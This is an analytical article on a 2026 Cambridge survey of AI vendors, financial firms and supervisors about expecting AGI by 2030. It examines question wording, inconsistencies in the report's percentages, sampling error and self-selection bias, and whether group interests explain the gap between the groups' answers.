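# Who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030: survey evidence from AI vendors, financial firms and supervisors, and the role of their interests

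## The Cambridge survey and what it found

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across the whole range of tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and people who follow the field closely disagree about when it will come. Most surveys on the subject ask AI researchers, forecasters or the general public. In April 2026, a research centre at the University of Cambridge published a survey of companies that sell AI to the financial sector, the banks and other firms that buy it, and the public authorities that oversee those firms. About half of the sellers and half of the buyers expected AGI by 2030, compared with 28% of the authorities.

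The organisations' interests may explain that gap. Sellers gain if customers believe that the technology is about to become very powerful, while an overseer gains little from the same belief. But this does not easily account for the buyers, who are paying for the technology and gave almost the same answers as the sellers. Judging the explanation requires some knowledge of who these organisations are and how they are connected.

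### Who ran the survey

The figures come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the university's business school. The Centre's 2020 survey of AI in finance, run with the World Economic Forum, covered financial firms but not their suppliers or supervisors. This time the Centre worked with Financial Innovation for Impact, with which it shares several staff, and with six partners: the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), the International Monetary Fund, the World Economic Forum, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Arab Monetary Fund and CGAP, which works on poor people's access to finance. World Bank staff helped design the questions. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the work, and the authors credit it with making the report possible.

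None of these bodies is an AI company. The partners commented on the method, passed the survey on to organisations they knew and wrote short contributions to the report, but they saw only anonymised data.

Forecasting was a small part of the surveys' purpose. The launch notice, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Global survey explores AI's future in financial services* (2025), describes them as a needs analysis to guide research and training, including courses in practical AI skills for financial authorities. Most of the questions are therefore about how far organisations have got with AI, what they gain from it and what worries them about it. AGI takes up only a few paragraphs and charts in a document of about 139 pages, and the press release, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), does not mention it.

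The Centre wrote three questionnaires, one each for financial firms, AI vendors and authorities, and ran them online between October 2025 and January 2026. It received usable answers from 628 organisations with operations in 151 jurisdictions. Of these, 203 were fintechs (young, digital-first financial companies), 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 were AI vendors and 130 were authorities. The researchers group the fintechs and traditional institutions together as "industry", a total of 352 firms. A senior manager, a technology lead or an official answered for each organisation.

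The three groups received largely different questionnaires. Authorities answered questions about the AI they saw in their markets and their own use of it, firms about governance, adoption and results, and vendors about their products and clients. Where themes overlapped, as with risks and the outlook for 2030, the researchers matched the questions so that they could compare the groups.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Survey on the intersect of fintech, banks, regulators and AI vendors* offered participating organisations the chance to be named in the report and invited to roundtables, but kept their answers confidential. A single vendor therefore could not gain publicity from its own answer about AGI, though vendors as a group might still gain from a high total. By December 2026 even the latest answers were almost a year old, which is a long time in this field.

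### Sellers, buyers and overseers

In this survey, an AI vendor is a company that sells AI products or services to financial firms. Most of the vendors are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and 56% have fewer than 50 employees. Of the 146 vendors, 60 make products only for finance, 27 sell general-purpose tools and 51 do both. Typical products search and match documents, check new customers' identity papers or flag transactions that look like fraud. Many vendors are customers of the leading laboratories because they build on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies adapt to narrower jobs. A third of them use Anthropic's models.

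Financial firms buy these products and often also deal directly with the laboratories; 76% of the firms use OpenAI's models. Much of the work is internal, such as automating routine processes and writing software, but firms also use AI to answer customers, detect fraud and decide who gets credit. Under a long-standing rule in financial regulation, the firm is responsible if a system wrongly refuses somebody a loan, even when an outside company built the system. The firm may then try to recover its loss from the vendor under their contract.

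That rule is hard to follow for a buyer who cannot see inside the product. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversee finance in Britain, surveyed firms there about this. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. The Chinese business outlet 凤凰网财经, citing the Financial Times, added in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety. About 100 firms completed that survey, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest caution about treating the views of buyers and sellers as independent, because a firm that learns what its AI can do from the company selling it may also learn from that company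 what to expect by 2030.

Supervisors, which the survey calls "regulators", are the central banks, financial regulators and other authorities that write rules for financial firms and check that they follow them. They oversee the soundness of banks, securities markets, insurance, payments or the treatment of consumers, and many do several of these jobs. They sell nothing and have less direct experience of AI than the firms do. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 24% of supervisors used no foundation model, against 5% of industry. Only 24% collected data on AI adoption by firms in their markets, and 18% on those firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

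The three groups disagree most visibly about who should be responsible when AI does harm. Among supervisors, 38% put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors leaned towards deciding case by case (35% and 39%), which in practice usually means by contract, or towards sharing the responsibility. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, Berchem describes the friction between firms and vendors over this as significant and unresolved, but notes that the established standard leaves liability squarely with the firms.

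Here the firms' answers, at least, fit their financial interests fairly well, since they would carry less of the burden under the arrangements they prefer. Even so, only 8% of firms and 3% of supervisors chose to make vendors directly liable. Answers to the AGI question don't allocate any such burden, so any influence of interests on them would have to be less direct.

### The results

Respondents marked which of six kinds of AI the world had already achieved and which they expected by 2030. The kinds ranged from ordinary data analytics to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that goes well beyond human ability. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches humans on all tasks. Respondents answered questions about risks in a separate part of the questionnaire.

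| | AI vendors | Industry | Supervisors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI by 2030 | 51% | 50% | 28% | 44% |
| Name AGI among top five risks | 5% | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| Expect ASI by 2030 | 29% | 32% | 24% | 28% |

The first row is based on 69 vendors, 165 firms and 33 supervisors. The second is based on 7 vendors, 33 firms and 16 supervisors, so its differences between groups reflect the answers of only a few organisations. The printed percentages also vary slightly within the report. One chart shows 53% of vendors and 51% of industry expecting AGI, and a passage on risk gives 50% for all respondents, although the counts support 44%.

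An *expectation share* is the percentage of respondents who say that AGI will arrive by a given date. The first row consists of expectation shares, which include the 6% of all respondents who marked AGI as already achieved. A *probability forecast* is a number from 0 to 100% that one respondent gives for an event by a date. The two measures can differ widely, so "51% of vendors" does not mean that vendors think there is a 51% chance. If every vendor put the chance at 60% and answered yes to anything more likely than not, the expectation share would be 100%. If they all put it at 40%, the share would be zero. A *risk citation share* is the percentage of respondents who include an item among their top five risks. A respondent who leaves AGI out may still think it dangerous but rank five other risks higher.

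The groups differ less on ASI, shown in the third row, than on AGI. The widest gap between groups is 23 points for AGI but eight for ASI, and financial firms were more likely than vendors to expect ASI. Among supervisors, 33 expected AGI by 2030 and 28 expected ASI, so most supervisors who expected AGI seem to have expected ASI as well. If a wish to promote AI were the main reason for the high numbers, one would expect vendors to lead on ASI too, and they don't. The numbers are too small to support that argument strongly.

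### How the authors read the figures

The authors say little about the AGI expectations. They call it "quite surprising" that 50% of industry and 51% of vendors expect AGI by 2030, a remark that applies to buyers as much as sellers. They do not say what they had expected or explain why the figure is lower among supervisors.

In the chapter on risks, they describe an "AGI paradox": respondents expect AGI within a few years, yet hardly any name it as a leading risk. They infer that priorities could shift very quickly over the next two or three years. AGI ranks 21st of 22 risks in the executive summary, and Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it "near bottom" in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the summary on the Centre's website. In the closing chapter, the same authors are calmer, suggesting that the contrast probably reflects "pragmatism rather than complacency", because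 AGI is too abstract to compete with problems firms already have, such as leaks of private data and false outputs.

These two readings are hard to reconcile. If respondents are simply being practical about a list of five, there is little paradox to resolve. Both readings are conjectures, since the authors do not report any respondents' explanations for their choices.

In the same chapter on risks, the authors write that each group's "interest and role" in the financial sector seem to drive its perception of risk, and some of their figures are consistent with this. Cyber and operational resilience worried 59% of supervisors and 32% of vendors. Dependence on critical outside suppliers worried 43% and 23%, and consumer protection 41% and 21%. Supervisors are responsible for keeping the financial system stable, so they would naturally give these risks more weight than vendors, whose products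 add to the dependence on outside suppliers.

Other numbers fit less well. The authors single out the decay of a model's accuracy and data over time as a vendors' concern, but 54% of both vendors and supervisors chose it. They say the same of bias in algorithms, which a larger share of supervisors chose than vendors (50% against 43%). Loss of human oversight, which might be expected to worry supervisors most, troubled 55% of the firms, 51% of the vendors and only 42% of the supervisors. Role probably explains part of the pattern but not all of it, so the authors are right to hedge with "seem".

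The Cambridge team applied this idea to risks. They said something similar about competition, where they thought vendors' expectation of disruption probably reflected their own part in bringing new companies into the market. They did not apply it to the date of AGI, so the claim that vendors expect AGI early because they sell AI is not one of their findings. It may be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

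### What to settle before using the figures

It is unclear what respondents had in mind when they marked AGI as "achieved", as 8% of industry answers did. The difference between supervisors and everyone else may partly reflect who replied, which could be tested by comparing organisations of similar size from the same regions. Whether it is unusual for half of a group to expect AGI by 2030 depends on how AI researchers and forecasters answer a comparable question. If the gap is real, it could come from what each group stands to gain, from sincere beliefs that happen to suit the people who hold them, or from a more ordinary difference, such as how much they use AI at work. The 9% figure also leaves open whether someone who expects machines to equal people at every task by 2030 could have good reason to leave that off a list of five worries.

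## What the 2030 question measured

The AGI figures come from one row in the survey's list of six kinds of AI. In each row, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance added the answers "achieved today" and "expected by 2030". Of the 602 organisations in this part of the survey, 228 expect AGI by 2030 and 39 think it is already here, which together make up the 44% for AGI.

| | Achieved today | Expected by 2030 | Total |
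|---|---|---|---|
| Data and predictive analytics | 53% (322) | 35% (211) | 88% |
| Generative AI | 47% (283) | 39% (232) | 86% |
| Classical machine learning | 46% (276) | 37% (225) | 83% |
| Agentic AI | 24% (145) | 57% (345) | 81% |
| AGI | 6% (39) | 38% (228) | 44% |
| ASI | 2% (9) | 26% (157) | 28% |

The charts almost certainly leave out at least one answer that respondents could choose. In the breakdown by group, the percentages in each row add up to less than 100, and the number of organisations counted varies by row. For firms, it works out at 327 for AGI but no more than 317 for ASI. Firms that skipped a row were evidently not counted in it, so those that were counted but marked neither "achieved" nor "expected" must have chosen something else. That might have been "after 2030", "never" or "don't know". On a question about competition in the same chapter, 52% of supervisors answered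 that it was too early to tell or that they did not know, against 24% of firms and 13% of vendors. If the AGI row offered a similar option, many supervisors may have chosen it. So although 28% expect AGI by 2030, the other 72% do not necessarily expect it later or never.

The Centre's report gives the answers but not the exact question. An appendix links to the three questionnaires on the survey platform Qualtrics, and their wording would settle several points that the report's labels leave open. The executive summary refers to AGI being "meaningfully achieved", the chapter on risks says respondents expect its "emergence", and one chart uses "achieved or emerging". These are different standards, since a technology can be emerging for years before anyone would call it achieved. The Centre also offered the survey in ten languages, so translators had to find their own equivalents for "achieved".

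The definition of AGI is similarly loose. The glossary defines it as parity with humans on all tasks or human-level capability across domains. Parity on all tasks is much harder to reach, because a system could match professionals in law, medicine and programming and still fail at a task that most people find easy. A respondent who was given only the technology's name would have used their own definition.

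### Existing somewhere, or in use in finance

"Achieved" can mean that a technology exists somewhere in the world (the capability reading) or that banks, insurers and other financial organisations are using it (the deployment reading). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates these two targets and adds a third, the transformation of society. It concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI arises because people define it differently or are forecasting different targets.

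The answers about familiar technologies suggest that many respondents were thinking of deployment. Only 47% marked generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as achieved, although it has been in wide public use since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The share was no higher for classical machine learning, the older statistical methods that banks use to score credit and detect fraud. If respondents were judging capability instead, more than half of these organisations would be wrong about tools that many of them use every day.

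The Centre also asked firms and supervisors how far they had got with three of these technologies themselves, which allows a comparison.

| | Firms: achieved today | Firms: at least piloting | Supervisors: achieved today | Supervisors: at least piloting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning | 48% | 75% | 37% | 53% |
| Generative AI | 56% | 71% | 28% | 52% |
| Agentic AI | 30% | 52% | 9% | 28% |

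In every row, fewer organisations call the technology achieved than are at least trying it out. For agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps on their own, 23% of firms had gone beyond a pilot, 30% called it achieved and 52% were at least piloting it. Many respondents seem to have counted established use but not trials. The difference between firms and supervisors also suggests that respondents judged by use. The same chatbots are available to both, but firms use them more and were twice as likely to call generative AI achieved.

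The setting would have encouraged this. In its invitation, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance told organisations that their answers would reflect "the realities of AI use and impact" in finance. The report also titles the chart "AI maturity", a term it uses elsewhere for how far an organisation has got with adoption. Its closing chapter describes the firms' answers about agentic AI as an expectation of "meaningful deployment by 2030".

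Deployment looks like the more common reading of the rows on familiar technologies, but it is unlikely to have been the only one. The paper introduces the same chart as showing a shift in AI "capabilities", a few lines before it mentions deployment. The low figure for generative AI could also reflect a high standard of quality, unrelated to use in finance. Somebody who has watched a chatbot invent facts might accept that the technology exists and still deny that anyone has "meaningfully achieved" it. This does not explain the answers on classical machine learning very well, though, because banks have long relied on those methods.

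### What the readings imply for AGI

If the question was about capability, half of the firms expect that by 2030 someone, perhaps a single laboratory, will have built a system that matches humans at everything. If it was about deployment, they also expect the financial sector to be using the system by then, which is a bolder forecast.

The longer the delay between invention and use, the bolder it is to forecast deployment by 2030. Respondents may have assumed a short delay, since 66% of the vendors said that their clients usually fully integrate a product within six months of buying it. By contrast, in a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as capability, was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Putting a fraud detector into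 a bank is a much smaller task than automating all work. Still, a respondent who thought the question was about deployment and took AGI to mean parity with humans on all tasks should have been more reluctant to tick the AGI box than one who was thinking only of a laboratory result.

It seems unlikely that half of the firms fully held the bolder view. Managers can judge generative AI from their company's use of it, but nobody has used AGI. The same person may well have answered the first four rows from experience at work and the last two from news reports. In that case, the AGI row is closer to a forecast of capability than the rows above it are. This explanation seems the most plausible, but it is a guess about how people answered, and interviewing a few respondents would test it better than further study of the percentages.

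If supervisors took the question to be about deployment, that could explain their lower figure. An official could expect laboratories to build AGI by 2030 but firms in their country to take longer to adopt it.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can shift estimates of AGI's arrival by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The Cambridge respondents were judging a date four or five years away, depending on whether they took "by 2030" to mean the beginning or the end of that year. A shift of 10 to 15 years could therefore change many of their answers.

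### Respondents who think AGI is already here

The 39 organisations that marked AGI as achieved were 26 firms, nine vendors and four supervisors. If AGI means parity with humans on all tasks, their answer is hard to defend for the winter of 2025–26, when 70% of the firms in the sample named false or unreliable outputs among their main worries about AI. Most of the 39 probably had a looser definition in mind. A chatbot that can discuss any subject is "general" in the everyday sense, and somebody who has just seen one draft a contract and debug a program might conclude that AGI has been achieved. Others may have ticked the wrong box. Nine respondents, six of them vendors, even marked superintelligence as achieved.

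Removing the 39 from the totals does not change much. The shares that expect AGI but do not think it has arrived are 43% for firms, 46% for vendors and 25% for supervisors. The gap between supervisors and the other two groups shrinks by four or five points but remains wide.

The more serious problem concerns the 228 who expect AGI by 2030. A loose definition is apparent when someone claims that AGI already exists, but not when someone expects it in a few years. If AGI means a noticeably better version of today's assistants, it is easy to expect it by 2030. The 39 show that some respondents used the term this way, but not how many others did.

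### Superintelligence as a check on the AGI answers

The ASI row provides a check on whether the answers are consistent. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, so anyone who expects it by 2030 should also expect AGI by then. In every group, the share expecting ASI is indeed no higher than the share expecting AGI, although the two shares are only four points apart among supervisors.

This is a weak test, because the totals do not show whether the same organisations are counted in both figures. Some organisations that ticked ASI may have left AGI blank. The Centre could check this by cross-tabulating the two rows.

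If everyone who chose superintelligence (ASI) also chose AGI, then 54% of the vendors that expect AGI also expect ASI by the same date. The proportion is 61% for financial firms and 85% for supervisors.

A respondent could have good reasons for giving both answers. If AI can do every task, it can also do AI research, and it might then improve itself quickly. Sarma and colleagues treat how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of very rapid progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and believes in such an acceleration can consistently expect superintelligence by 2030. That position is harder to hold for someone who expects AGI only in 2030, because superintelligence would have to follow within months.

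Respondents may also have treated both terms as names for very powerful AI. The glossary would not have helped, as it has no entry for superintelligence. Or they may have ticked the same box in each remaining row, as people often do with long lists. It seems more likely that supervisors blurred the terms than that 28 authorities had adopted a theory of accelerating progress. However, their two totals differ by only five organisations, so this is weak evidence. If respondents did blur the terms, the 28% would measure a general sense that AI is about to change dramatically, which is vaguer than a belief in human parity.

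### Why the percentages vary within the report

Most of the differences between the printed AGI percentages come from the denominator, that is, the number of organisations by which the authors divided.

- **Vendors, 51% or 53%.** Both figures describe the same 69 vendors. A result of 51% requires a base of 134 to 136, and 53% a base of 130 or 131. The authors seem to have left out a few more vendors in one chart than in the other.
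- **Firms, 50% or 51%.** This is only rounding. The 165 firms make up 50.5% of 327, or 50.46% to be exact, which rounds down to 50%. Adding the rounded figures for "achieved" (8%) and "expected" (43%) gives 51%.
- **All respondents, 44% or 46%.** Dividing the 267 positive answers by 602 gives 44%. But 602 includes organisations that skipped the AGI row, whereas the percentages for the separate groups leave them out. The bases behind the group figures add up to somewhere between 573 and 581, which gives about 46%.
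- **All respondents, 50%.** This figure, from the chapter on risks, would need a base of 534, and nothing in the charts corresponds to that. The authors probably carried over the result for firms by mistake.

The executive summary makes a similar slip about agentic AI. It gives 81% as the share of industry respondents who expect it by 2030, and Garvey and colleagues repeat this in their summary on the Centre's website. The 81% covers all three groups together, and the figure for firms is 90%.

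None of this changes the main pattern. Even if the denominator includes every organisation in the sample, including those that never reached the question, 47% of firms, 47% of vendors and 25% of supervisors expected AGI by 2030, a gap of more than 21 points between supervisors and the other two groups. "About half" and "about a quarter" are as precise as the data allow. The figure for all respondents, however it is calculated, deserves less attention than the group figures because it depends on how many supervisors were in the sample. Twice as many supervisors with the same split of answers would have lowered it.

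### From shares to probabilities

A small difference in belief can greatly change an expectation share, because the share is not a probability. If respondents tick "expected" when their own probability passes 50%, a group whose members are all at 55% has a share of 100%, while a group all at 45% has a share of 0%. This ten-point difference, which few people could reliably detect in their own beliefs, would produce the largest possible contrast in the chart.

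Real groups are more mixed, and many different mixtures lead to the same share. The average probability in a group can be written as

average = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

where *s* is the expectation share, *a* is the average probability among those who tick the box and *b* is the average among those who do not. The survey gives *s* and leaves *a* and *b* unknown. The table shows what happens for four invented pairs of values.

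| Those who tick (*a*) | Those who do not (*b*) | Group average if 50% tick | Group average if 28% tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 32% |
| 55% | 5% | 30% | 19% |
| 95% | 45% | 70% | 59% |

With the values in the top row, firms and supervisors would hardly disagree, but they would fall on different sides of a cutoff in the middle of their range of opinions. In the second row, respondents are split into a confident group and a sceptical one, and firms are more often in the confident group. The charts would look identical in both cases.

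If respondents tick when they put the probability above 50%, and half of them tick, the group's average estimate could be anywhere between 25% and 75%. It would be near 25% if those who tick are barely above 50% and the others see no chance at all, and near 75% if those who tick are certain and the others are just below 50%. If 28% tick, the average could be anywhere from 14% to 64%. These ranges overlap so much that supervisors could, in principle, think AGI more likely on average than firms do.

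Such extremes are improbable. It is more realistic to assume that opinions in each group follow a bell curve, with most people near the average. If about two-thirds of a group are within ten points of its average, shares of 50% and 28% correspond to averages of 50% and 44%. If opinions are twice as spread out, the averages are 50% and 38%. The 22-point gap in the charts would then reflect a gap of six or 12 points between the groups' average opinions.

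There might even be no gap in belief between the two groups. People differ in how sure they want to be before they write "expected", and an official who has to answer for public statements may want to be surer than a manager at a start-up. If both groups' beliefs followed the wider of the two bell curves, centred on 50%, and firms ticked the box at 50% but supervisors only at about 62%, then 50% of firms and 28% of supervisors would tick it, as in the survey.

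Careless paraphrase lowers the cut-off instead. The SME Finance Forum, a network focused on lending to smaller businesses, wrote in its notice of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report that a substantial share of respondents believe AGI "could be achieved within this decade". Someone who gives AGI a one-in-ten chance could agree with that but would presumably not have ticked "expected".

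The share of a group that ticked the box gives some information about the group's middle respondent. If half of the firms tick the box, and they do so when they put the chance above 50%, then the middle firm thinks AGI is about as likely as not to arrive by 2030, which makes 2030 roughly its median date. The middle supervisor's median date is later, but the survey cannot show whether it is 2032 or 2060. In many other surveys, respondents give dates or probabilities directly, and the middle firm's estimate is the closest comparison the Cambridge data allow. The comparison holds only if the firms' cut-off was near 50% and they meant the same thing by AGI as respondents to the other survey.

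## Who answered, and whether the gaps between groups are real

The Cambridge respondents were volunteers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reached them through its partners' networks, direct approaches to organisations and LinkedIn. It does not say how many organisations it invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

A random sample starts from a list of the whole population, called a sampling frame, and gives everyone on it a known chance of selection. No complete list of the world's fintechs or AI vendors exists. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US government, points out that it is hard to define who has been left out without a frame. Still, the Centre's report contains some good clues about who is missing.

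### Who is missing

Firms that do little with AI are probably the largest missing group. Only 3% of the firms in the sample reported very limited AI adoption or none, and the Centre warns that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Volunteer samples commonly have this problem. NORC, an American survey organisation, warns in *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* that they over-represent engaged and opinionated people and inherit the biases of the networks used to recruit them. The rewards for taking part would have added to the effect. In its launch notice, Cambridge Judge Business School promised participants insights for their "product strategy" and a comparison of their capabilities with those of their peers, but a bank with no AI would have little use for either.

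Big financial institutions are also scarce in the sample. Of the 352 firms, 129 have fewer than 50 employees and only 19 have more than 50,000. The Centre describes no weighting, so a start-up counts as much as a global bank, and the Central Bank of Seychelles counts as much as the European Central Bank.

The supervisors are easier to examine because the Centre prints a list of them. Nearly half are central banks. The list includes the Bank of England and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority but no authority from the United States, mainland China or Japan. The only two from North America are Canadian. Since most of the leading AI laboratories are American or Chinese, the sample lacks the officials who work closest to them. Those officials might be more impressed by what they have seen, or more sceptical of what the laboratories promise, so it is hard to guess whether their absence raises or lowers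 the 28%.

The vendors' 51% is mostly the opinion of small companies that sell software to banks and insurers. Of the 144 vendors that gave their size, 81 have fewer than 50 employees, 35 have 50 to 500, and 28 are larger. Any leading AI laboratory that took part would be among those 28, and its answer would be one of about 135 to the AGI question. The figure therefore provides almost no evidence of what the companies trying to build AGI expect.

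### How much could be chance

Suppose for the moment that each group were a random sample. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to the next, is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share that expects AGI and *n* is the number of organisations that answered. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

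| | Expect AGI | Answered (approx.) | Share | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 165 | 327 | 50% | 2.8 points | 45% to 56% |
| AI vendors | 69 | 135 | 51% | 4.3 points | 43% to 60% |
| Supervisors | 33 | 118 | 28% | 4.1 points | 20% to 36% |

The standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For industry and supervisors this is √(2.8² + 4.1²), or about 5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of just under 10 points, so the 22-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 32 points. If firms and supervisors in general held the same view, random samples of this size would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

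Vendors and supervisors differ by 23 points (interval roughly 11 to 35), while vendors and industry differ by only 1 point (interval about minus 9 to 11).

A survey of this size could easily have produced that last result even if vendors were 10 points more likely than firms to expect AGI, or several points less likely, so it does not prove that the two groups agree. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take more than 1,500 organisations in each group. The data do count against a very large difference between vendors and firms, such as the one that separates both from supervisors.

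### What the intervals leave out

These calculations account only for random sampling error, and the Centre did not choose its respondents at random. AAPOR (2016), the American association of survey researchers, notes in its guidance on non-random samples that the simple formula usually gives too small a margin, and that any such margin assumes the estimate is roughly unbiased. The pollster Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the association's older, stricter position that a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample "is misleading". Under AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* (2026), researchers may publish one only if they explain the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. The Centre prints no margins for the AGI figures, which is consistent with that rule.

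The intervals are still useful as a minimum test. If a gap could easily arise by chance in a random sample, it deserves little attention in a worse sample, and this applies to the 1-point gap between vendors and firms. The 22-point gap is too large to arise easily by chance in a random sample, but it may still reflect bias.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend that election pollsters report a total margin of error, which accounts for non-response as well as sampling error. The full margin cannot be calculated here because the number of organisations that ignored the invitation is unknown. But a worst case can be calculated for those that took part and gave no usable answer about AGI, which were about 25 firms and 12 supervisors. If none of those firms expected AGI and all of those supervisors did, the shares expecting it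 would be 47% of firms and 35% of supervisors, and the gap would shrink to 12 percentage points.

Organisations that never replied are a bigger problem. Suppose only 28% of all financial firms expect AGI by 2030, the same share as among the supervisors who answered. For half of the financial firms that replied to expect it, firms that expect AGI by 2030 would have to have been about 2.6 times as likely to reply as the rest (0.72 divided by 0.28).

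Enthusiasm for AI seems unlikely to have produced a bias that strong. In an invented example, half of all firms are heavily engaged with AI, and these firms are three times as likely as the others to reply. If 60% of the engaged firms and 20% of the others expected AGI, the survey would show 50% when the true share for all firms was 40%, so even this severe bias would add only 10 points.

The same bias presumably affected supervisors, since an authority with an AI team is more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI. But the gap is affected only if the bias was stronger in one group than the other. It may well have been weaker among supervisors, because a central bank cannot easily ignore a request that comes through the Bank for International Settlements or the International Monetary Fund, even if it has little interest in AI. In the sample, 48% of supervisors were still exploring AI or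 hardly using it, compared with 18% of firms. That fits a weaker bias, but it would also be true if supervisors in general use AI less than firms do. Self-selection has probably pushed up the figures for firms and vendors, perhaps by a good deal, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Income and region

A *composition effect* occurs when two groups answer differently because their members differ in some other way, such as where they are. If location alone determined the answers, its effect on a gap would be easy to calculate:

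effect = difference in the groups' make-up × difference in expectations between locations

The Centre divides countries into advanced economies, which the World Bank classes as high-income, and emerging and developing economies. Emerging and developing economies supply 58% of the firms, 47% of the vendors and 61% of the supervisors. Because the shares for firms and supervisors differ by only 3 points, national income could explain only 3 of the 22 points between the two groups, even if everyone in rich countries expected AGI and nobody in poorer ones did. It could matter more for vendors, whose share is 14 points below that of supervisors, but an expectation gap of 20 points between richer and poorer countries would still contribute only about 3 points.

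Region is harder to analyse, partly because the Centre seems to have counted firms in two ways. Firms and vendors could name every region where they operate, and the average vendor named two. But in a chart about the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, the Centre appears to have placed each firm in only one region. The table shows both counts for firms.

| | Firms operating there | Firms, one region each | Vendors operating there | Supervisors |
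|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 36% | 28% | 39% | 12% |
| Europe | 33% | 24% | 45% | 27% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 29% | 24% | 30% | 25% |
| North America | 16% | 6% | 38% | 2% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 16% | 7% | 27% | 19% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 14% | 11% | 22% | 15% |

North America probably doesn't explain the whole gap between industry and supervisors, although it is home to many AI companies and much of the talk about AGI, and is almost absent among supervisors. Even on the extreme assumption that all 56 firms operating there answered the question and expected AGI, removing them would leave 109 of 271 firms (40%) expecting it. Among supervisors outside North America, the share would be 28%, or slightly lower if the Canadians were among those expecting AGI. That leaves a gap of about 12 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22. If only the 21 firms in the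 narrower count of North American firms were removed, 47% of the rest of industry would expect AGI.

So North America cannot explain the whole difference between firms and supervisors, and it very probably explains little of it. For vendors, the published totals do not rule out that North America explains the whole difference from supervisors. If all 56 vendors operating in North America expected AGI, only 13 of the other 79 (16%) would, which is below the figure for supervisors, but this pattern is very unlikely.

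Asia-Pacific is as likely as North America to account for some of the gap, since its share of firms is more than twice its share of supervisors. Removing every firm that operates there, on the same extreme assumption, would leave the remaining firms at 20%, but this limit is too loose to be useful. Counting each firm once, the two regions together account for 34% of firms and 14% of supervisors, a difference of 20 points. If organisations there were 30 points more likely to expect AGI than organisations elsewhere, the regions' larger share among firms would account for 6 points of the gap. Even if every organisation in the two regions expected AGI and none elsewhere did, it would account for only 20 points, so by this count it cannot explain the whole gap.

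Differences in who answered can hide a gap between groups as well as create one. Vendors and firms have nearly identical totals, but vendors are much more likely to operate in North America. If working there makes people expect AGI sooner, then vendors would be less likely than similar firms to expect it by 2030, and the near-identical totals would be a coincidence.

### What region and income cannot rule out

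"Industry" combines fintechs, which make up 58% of the group, with banks, insurers and other traditional institutions. Fintechs are ahead in adopting AI, but the published AGI figures do not separate the two. If 60% of fintechs expected AGI, only about 38% of traditional institutions would, not far above the figure for supervisors. The gap would then be as much between fintechs and traditional institutions as between industry and supervisors.

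The Centre also gives no breakdown of respondents by job, so it is unclear who filled in the form. At a vendor with 20 employees it may have been the founder, and at a central bank an economist or a lawyer. Technical staff may expect AGI sooner than lawyers do, or executives sooner than the people who have to make the software work. If the mix of jobs differs between the groups, occupation could explain part of the gap. Differences in how much respondents use AI could have a similar effect.

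Respondents were most likely giving a personal view when they answered the question about artificial general intelligence by 2030, although the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance addressed its invitation to "your institution". Many of the survey's other questions concern facts about an organisation, such as what it spends on AI, and a well-informed employee can report those on its behalf. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows for this, since it counts individuals who represent organisations as survey participants. But few banks or regulators are likely to have an official position on whether machines will match humans at every task by 2030, so a colleague at the same institution might have given a different answer.

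"28% of supervisors expect AGI" therefore means that 28% of the officials who answered expect it, not that 33 authorities studied the matter and reached that conclusion. The Centre suspects that the people who answered for firms were often those championing AI inside the company. The Centre raises this about reported profits, but it applies at least as strongly to forecasts, which can't be checked against accounts.

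If officials were also more cautious than managers about ticking "expected", the two groups' answers would really differ, but by more than their beliefs do.

### Cross-tabulations that would help

The Centre already has much of what it needs to test these possibilities. It grouped firms in twelve ways, including by type, region, size, AI spending and stage of adoption, and grouped vendors and supervisors similarly where it could. It published several of the resulting comparisons for agentic AI but none for AGI.

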